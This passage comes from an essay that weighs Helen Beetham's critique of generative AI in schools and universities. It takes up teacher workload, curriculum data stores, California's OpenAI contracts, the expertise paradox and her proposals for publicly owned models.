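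The available evidence comes mostly from schools. In *The Hidden Cost of AI in Schools*, Mishra (2025) discusses interviews with 57 secondary teachers in Sweden and Australia, all of whom had used generative AI and felt confident about it. They spent time checking, rejecting and rewriting what it produced, because it lacked information about their pupils and school. The interviews show that generated lesson plans create work as well as saving it, but cannot establish which effect is larger.

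Faster planning may not solve the workload problem. The Australian state of New South Wales gave teachers ready-made lesson plans and resources to save them time, but researchers concluded that this had not dealt with the root of the problem, according to EducationHQ's *Double-edged sword*. The scheme did not depend on AI, but its aim was much the same. Even if teachers did save time, Beetham's main concern would remain, because managers could use that time to give each teacher more students.

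She also doubts that teachers need the tools. She told Vidal that if teachers can define what a class needs, then check and adapt what an AI application produces, they can probably adapt their materials in more conventional ways. But being able to do a job unaided is not a reason to refuse help with it. Her better argument is that teachers need to understand their materials so that they can change an activity on the spot when it goes wrong. An experienced teacher can gain this understanding while rewriting a generated plan. A new teacher may not know what to rewrite, so the expertise paradox could affect teachers too. However, the teachers in those interviews were already confident users.

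The extra marking work that Beetham described to Vidal also affects feedback, because a teacher who cannot tell what a student did does not know what guidance to give. Markers in the experiment by Baines and colleagues correctly identified AI use in 76% and 83% of the essays. They relied mostly on citations that no student could have remembered under those conditions, and found it hard to detect AI use without this clue. Coursework usually contains citations, so the clue would not help markers there.

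### Lesson plans and pupils' work as data

Beetham also argues that companies use teachers' work to make products that they then sell back to teachers. On Pondering AI, she described a new British government contract for a "data pool" that would cover the whole national curriculum and include anonymised data from "generations of students".

The project exists, and its contents partly match her description. The education magazine Tes reported that the government planned to spend £3 million on a collection of good-quality material for AI developers, including model lesson plans and samples of pupils' work. The Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence in schools* (2025) adds that 16 developers received a share of £1 million to build tools for teachers from this "content store". Beetham's description was too broad, because samples of work are much less than the records of progress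 that teachers have compiled on generations of pupils. It may become more accurate if the government follows the Tony Blair Institute's *Generation Ready*, which recommends opening the store to more users and adding more data, with strong safeguards.

The project also responds to Beetham's complaint that chatbots reproduce American, standardised ideas of education because their training data contains so much American material. Oak National Academy, a publicly funded provider of free lessons, has offered AI developers more than 13,000 lessons based on the national curriculum under an open licence. It argues that most AI tools in schools lack information about what a class of 12-year-olds should already understand in science, and it is mapping how topics connect so that tools can use this information. This supports Beetham's view that the useful part of such tools comes from teachers. The lessons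 also resemble the publicly owned resources she favours, except that private companies can build products on them.

### How her forecasts turned out

In early 2024, Beetham's *Things don't only get better* predicted that general-purpose models might not keep improving. Her main reason was that AI companies kept launching new products, when she thought they would have improved the underlying models if that were easy. She also drew on cognitive scientists who argue that human-like general intelligence is computationally out of reach. In 2025 she told Pondering AI that there were "lots of reasons" to expect systems not to keep improving, and later told Vidal that generative AI "hasn't kept improving with scale".

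She was wrong about this, and mathematics is a clear example. In October 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of mathematics papers written by one of its models. The Xena Project reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) that about 45% of them came with proofs in a form that a computer can check. Some of the progress came from better training methods, so a narrow claim about the benefits of size alone would be easier to defend. But Beetham was predicting what the products would be able to do, and a delayed release or a disappointing model was weak evidence of that. A system can also improve a great deal without reaching human-like general intelligence.

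Her doubts about productivity have held up better. In *After Expertise* she cited the economist Daron Acemoglu's prediction that generative AI might raise productivity by less than 0.55% over ten years. It is too early to judge that figure, but studies of programmers show why output is a poor guide to productivity. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2025 experiment in which experienced developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Tools have since improved, but MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% and software releases by only 30%. That is still a large increase, so Beetham was right to distrust the grander promises but would be wrong to conclude that there are no gains.

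Stronger models do not refute the expertise paradox, because the paradox is about what learners become able to do. A model that makes fewer mistakes is safer for a novice to trust, which weakens the claim that using it well takes expertise. But it also gives the novice less reason to practise and makes it harder for her to notice what she has not learned. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, 37% of whom described taking on work that had previously been beyond them. It concludes that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, so developers still have to provide the judgement.

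The paradox would disappear for any task a model did reliably enough that nobody needed to check its work. Teachers would then have to decide whether students should learn the skill anyway, as a basis for something harder or for its own sake. Schools faced that decision when calculators became cheap, and they still teach arithmetic.

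## Whether universities are handing their purpose to AI companies

Schools decided for themselves to keep teaching arithmetic. Beetham doubts that universities are making the equivalent decision about generative AI on educational grounds. She thinks they are letting an industry with different aims settle what teaching and degrees are for. Her argument, which she spread over several essays and interviews, runs roughly as follows:

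1. Universities had already measured, standardised and outsourced much of their work, which made it easy to automate.
2. Their leaders believe that AI will fill the future whatever they do, so they adopt it.
3. By adopting it, they help create the market that AI investors are counting on.
4. Expert knowledge moves into the companies' systems, and professions and universities then pay to use it.
5. Ordinary degrees lose value, while elite universities go on teaching people in person.

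### Pre-automation

Beetham calls the groundwork for this "pre-automation". Managers standardise and measure a kind of work, split it into parts and outsource what they can. Machines can then take over the parts. In her Oxford slides, Beetham starts this history with Charles Babbage, who wrote in 1833 that dividing labour, mental as well as mechanical, lets an employer buy exactly the skill each process needs.

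In *After Expertise* she applies this to universities. Academics' careers depend on counts of papers and citations, and students' work passes through plagiarism checkers, automated marking and progress dashboards. On Pondering AI, she explained how automated essay marking, which is common in the United States, changes what people value. A marking program can score only the features of writing that it can model statistically. Teachers then mark for those features, and students learn to produce them. Language models were trained on a great deal of such writing, so they are good at writing essays that pass.

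This is convincing as history, and it means AI companies are not to blame for all of the problem. But standard criteria also protect students, a point Beetham mostly leaves out. She recalls that someone at university once praised her for "writing like a man", and argues that standardised writing favours middle-class, white, English-speaking and typically male authors. The story could equally support common criteria and anonymous marking, which exist partly to stop tutors from rewarding whatever sounds authoritative to them. A university that abandoned standards would need some other way to protect students from prejudice.

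### AI realism

Beetham told Pondering AI that few of the educators she meets are still enthusiastic about AI, but most expect graduate work to be full of it. She calls this belief AI realism. In *Artificial intelligence is the opposite of education* she suggests that university leaders adopt AI mainly because they can no longer imagine another future worth working for. Objecting has bad consequences for the people who do it, so people keep quiet, and then they have a stake in the future that would prove them right to have done so. Wheeler (2025) took up the idea in *Reclaiming Pedagogical Agency in the Age of AI Realism* after hearing Beetham discuss it with Audrey Watters, a historian of education technology. Wheeler urged colleagues to resist "narratives of inevitability".

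AI companies encourage the belief. OpenAI's head of education told Fortune that AI was "becoming critical infrastructure" for universities. Larsen says in *Big AI vs academia* that some universities also license the models to avoid being called luddites. He runs Studiosity, an education technology company, so he is not a neutral observer.

The University of California gave a plainer reason for its agreement with OpenAI in November 2026. It said that people across the university already used AI and that the agreement would give them access on terms the university had negotiated. Leaders can act on that reason without predicting how AI will develop. Beetham's case against inevitability was also easier to make when she expected the technology to stall, but it has not stalled. She can still argue that widespread use does not settle whether a university should buy a chatbot for everyone, or which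 company it should buy from.

### What two Californian systems bought

California State University, the largest public four-year university system in the United States, announced its first agreement with OpenAI in February 2025. According to Michigan Public's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026), the $17 million contract was awarded without competitive bidding. It paid for ChatGPT Edu, a version of the chatbot for educational institutions. The system renewed the agreement in May 2026. Local News Matters (2026) reports that it will pay $13 million a year for three years to cover more than 470,000 students and 63,000 staff, while it faces budget cuts. The first contract lasted 18 months, so the annual price has risen by about 15%, though it is still only about $24 per person.

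The University of California, a separate system, has more than half as many students as California State but pays less than a tenth as much per year. Its agreement costs $1.2 million and runs for one year from 1 December 2026, according to Daily Bruin's *UC signs deal with OpenAI to expand AI access, lower costs* (2026). LAist's *UC gives students free access to ChatGPT* (2026) describes it as full access for all students and faculty.

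These contracts offer a way to test Beetham's claim that speculative investors can make a bad bet profitable if they have the power to create the market for it. She argues that generative AI cannot earn its investors a profit until organisations hand over a large part of knowledge production to it, and that education leaders who insist on adoption are helping to make this happen.

The fees are trivial compared with the billions that investors have put into OpenAI. But the low price at the University of California fits Beetham's argument quite well, because a company that charges so little probably wants something else from the deal, such as graduates who are used to its product. Still, universities did not create the demand, since Beetham was already saying in 2023 that every student used ChatGPT. Buying access also doesn't make everyone a user. The Poly Post's *CSU system renews $39M OpenAI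 contract* (2026) reports that only about 47% of California State's staff and students had activated their accounts.

The way the two systems reached their decisions gives Beetham better support. In *A dirty secret in disguise*, student journalist DeHoyos complains that California State's chief procurement officer signed the first contract without faculty consent. California State University says that its advisory committee on generative AI and three subcommittees unanimously recommended the renewal. The faculty union and the student association still objected, and students at San Diego State protested in October 2026 to have the contract cancelled, as reported by Hyson (2026) in *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI*.

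At the University of California, members of the Academic Senate, which represents the faculty, learned of the final decision one hour before the public did. Susannah Scott, who chairs the senate's council, had written three weeks earlier that the council did not oppose AI or giving researchers access to it. After the announcement she wrote that faculty disagreed about the agreement but were "united in our concern about the decision-making process", the Daily Bruin reports. The administration chose the supplier without its academics, but the agreement leaves each teacher free to decide whether to use AI in a course.

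Beetham also worries about data, writing in *After Expertise* that academic content is "part of the deal" when universities use AI products, because companies monitor it to improve their systems. California State says that protecting privacy was its highest consideration in choosing OpenAI, and the University of California says the agreement will protect its members' data. According to Oxford Law Blogs, what people type into Yale's platform is not used to train external models. If universities hold companies to such terms, a student probably gives away less through a university account than through a free personal one. Since students will use chatbots anyway, that is a reason to sign a contract.

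### Paying rent on knowledge

Beetham says that AI companies are drawing professional knowledge into "data structures" that the professions "must lease it back from". She gives the examples of academic publishers offering their catalogues for training and AI companies paying programmers, doctors and lawyers to write model answers. Companies also tell organisations to become "AI ready" by preparing their internal documents so that a chatbot can search them before it answers. Staff do that preparation, and she thinks more of the value of their work then goes to whoever owns the system.

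Beetham is right that knowledge is moving into these systems, but her phrase "exorbitant rents", from *After Expertise*, is a poor description of $24 a year. Knowledge copied into a model also stays where it was. A doctor who has written model answers can still treat patients, and the library still has its journals. The comparison with rent works only if a university lets its own supply of knowledge run down, for instance by cancelling journals or training fewer specialists, and then has no alternative when the price rises. Universities can guard against this. Dartmouth, for example, offers models hosted on its own machines as well as products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

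### "AI instead of education"

In her interview with Vidal, Beetham said that the large AI companies are keen to sell to schools and universities for now, because they want subscriptions, content and data. She said their long-term vision is "AI instead of education", and mentioned Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, and the investor Marc Andreessen's hope that every child will have an AI tutor from birth. She considers this future a fantasy, but fears the more practical risk that companies will use what they have learned from education to sell products that weaken it.

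Beetham explains why she sees AI and education as opposites in the 2025 essay of that name. Education brings people into communities where they must give reasons and can question other people's. Language models also depend on human reasoning, but the data workers, engineers and users who supply it cannot see one another's work or agree on a shared project, as members of a university department can. Other people can subscribe to the results but cannot join in. She admits that universities have often been closed and unfair, but at least researchers have to justify their rules to one another.

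The contrast is too sharp. Anyone with the training can question a computer-checked proof without knowing how a model found it, and students who critique a chatbot's answer in a seminar are doing what Beetham wants from education. Her description fits a student who works alone and accepts whatever the chatbot produces.

Her evidence about the companies' intentions is also thin. She told Pondering AI that Musk, the investor Peter Thiel and the American vice-president JD Vance do not think most young people should have three or four years to study and develop themselves. None of them runs OpenAI, and a company that sells licences to universities has some reason to want universities to survive.

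Beetham borrows the management theorist Stafford Beer's principle that the purpose of a system is what it does. By that standard, whether universities are replacing teachers matters more than what investors say in interviews. CalMatters' *Cal State faculty push to prevent AI tools from replacing them* (2026) reports on a union-backed bill that would bar California State from replacing faculty with generative AI. Cal State is OpenAI's largest university customer. More than a year after it signed up, teachers feared replacement, but the article notes few examples of the university trying to replace them.

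### The right to education

Beetham gave the argument a legal basis in May 2025 with *How the right to education is undermined by AI*. UNESCO had asked for contributions on AI and the future of education, and the organisers asked contributors not to publish their submissions. Beetham submitted one and wrote this essay separately for her newsletter.

Beetham starts from Article 26 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which makes education a right, and from later treaties that say it should aim at the full development of the personality and participation in a free society. If education is a right, public bodies are responsible for it and society as a whole decides what it is for. She sees three threats. Schools and universities use predictive AI to monitor students and make decisions about their futures. Generative AI concentrates educational content in a few companies, favours dominant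 languages and replaces relationships with teachers. Finally, stories about an AI future narrow education to preparation for insecure, closely monitored work.

The treaties do not specify which tools a public education may use, and Beetham accepts that private interests can help provide it. Universities have long bought textbooks from commercial publishers. She therefore has to show that AI products either harm learning or escape public control, but in her list of documented harms she mixes evidence about students with much more distant matters, such as data centres and warfare. She also writes that none of the regulation or impact assessment that earlier reports called for had happened. The European Union had passed its AI Act in 2024, with rules for systems that grade or admit students, although those rules were not yet in force.

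The right to education can also support the purchases she opposes. Under Article 26, access to higher education should be equal and based on merit. The University of California defended its agreement on similar grounds, saying that students had uneven access to AI tools and should be able to use them whether or not they could afford them. Beetham could answer that equal access to something that damages learning is no benefit. That answer depends on whether AI tools do damage learning, and the experiments have had mixed results.

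### Mass degrees and elite teaching

Beetham told Pondering AI that education could become "even more of a two-tier" system. Wealthy families already choose schools with little technology and plenty of expert teachers, while everyone else gets an app that is always available. She expects the same in universities, where elite institutions will go on producing leading experts but "mass expertise" is at risk. She uses that term for most people's hope of becoming skilled and qualified enough to improve their lives.

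Elite universities such as Yale, Dartmouth and Columbia also provide AI, though. The University of Chicago gave students and faculty a free AI platform in September 2024, months before California State announced its first contract, and the Chicago Maroon reports that it has since arranged access to Anthropic's Claude. Beetham could still be right, because her prediction is about who keeps human teachers. A rich university can add a chatbot to its small classes, whereas one cutting its budget may be tempted to replace those classes with a chatbot. Class sizes and teaching hours over several years would show whether this is happening.

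Equal access may not produce equal benefits either. In the Middlebury experiment, the students with the weakest earlier results gained almost nothing from using AI. If that holds elsewhere, giving everyone the same chatbot would widen the gap between students even if universities kept all their teachers.

### Do employers want "AI-ready" graduates?

Universities often defend adopting AI by saying that employers expect it. In early 2025 Beetham said this "has not played out". She described companies that recruit through days of teamwork where candidates cannot use AI, because otherwise those with the most expensive subscriptions would do best. She also thought businesses would not want unskilled staff who use AI as though they were skilled.

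Students feel the pressure regardless of what employers want. The University of Sydney's *What Should Education Look Like in the Age of AI?* reports that most students use AI in their studies and worry about its effect on jobs, while few think universities are preparing them well enough. HEPI found near-universal use among British undergraduates, which also suggests pressure. But neither source shows what employers look for. The University of California's plan for OpenAI to help its careers services teach students to use AI in job applications doesn't show this either, since OpenAI has a product to promote.

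Choudhuri's survey of Microsoft developers is more relevant to the question. Many of them used AI to do work they couldn't do before, but they still had to use their own judgement. The survey suggests that a graduate who refused to use AI would struggle in that job. Beetham was therefore too dismissive of demand for people who can work with AI, at least in software, but she has good reason to doubt that a course in operating it is the right preparation.

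Beetham also objects to designing a curriculum "for AI". In a passage Belshaw quotes in *AI and bullshit jobs*, she argues that graduates should prepare for problems such as climate change, inequality and the shortage of care. She adds, "If AI can 'do' your job, you deserve a better job." That is a reasonable ambition for a university, but it will not reassure a graduate who needs a job now and can't find a better one.

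### Is the problem AI or its owners?

Much of this argument concerns business models, so Downes's distinction between hyper-capitalism and neutral AI matters here. If he is right, showing that the companies do harm does not show that the technology itself is harmful.

Beetham would reject the word "neutral". She told Vidal that models are "inherently ideological", because people's judgements enter through the training data, the ratings and the instructions that steer a chatbot. She is right, but people's judgements also shape reading lists, and she does not want universities to give those up. In practice she accepts most of Downes's distinction, since she recommends small models under public or community ownership.

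Public ownership would address only some of Beetham's complaints. It could keep student data out of commercial hands and let educators decide what a model is for. But it would not solve the expertise paradox, because a student who has a publicly owned chatbot write an essay misses the same practice as one who uses ChatGPT. Beetham's argument about learning applies to any capable system, so Downes's objection does not weaken it.

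### From criticism to a programme

Mark Carrigan asked in 2023 how people who reject generative AI can get beyond criticising it, and he has since favoured steering its adoption. Beetham answers with a programme she calls "repurpose, rebuild, refuse". It includes small public models, spaces without data systems, courses that investigate AI's harms as well as its uses, independent research into its long-term effects on students, and teacher training free of AI lobbyists. *After Expertise* adds that universities should regulate AI for the well-being of staff and students, and give teachers paid time to respond to ideas in development.

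She argues that universities have the expertise for much of this, because they had the most innovative AI laboratories until about 2014 and still employ many engineers. Universities and governments would carry most of the responsibility, because a single lecturer cannot negotiate with OpenAI.

Some of this is already practical. CalMatters' *Why California's universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026) reports that the University of California and the state's community colleges are discussing an expansion of their own alternatives, to save money and avoid risks to data. These reasons are more modest than Beetham's. The University of California also signed with OpenAI in the same month, so a university can evidently build its own systems and still buy a company's.

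The proposals that Carrigan praised cover public models, teaching and research, and someone who wants to steer adoption can support them. Beetham's call to refuse partnerships with the AI industry is harder to combine with his approach, and it is the part of her programme where she says least about how to succeed. She appeals to solidarity among students and educators, and to education leaders, whom she elsewhere accuses of helping to make the industry's market.

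The disputes in California suggest more specific means. Faculty can demand a say before the administration signs a contract, a union can seek a law against replacing teachers, and students can campaign against renewing the contract. Only the students were asking for refusal in Beetham's sense. The senate's council did not object to AI as such but wanted to help decide how the university would use it, which is much closer to steering.
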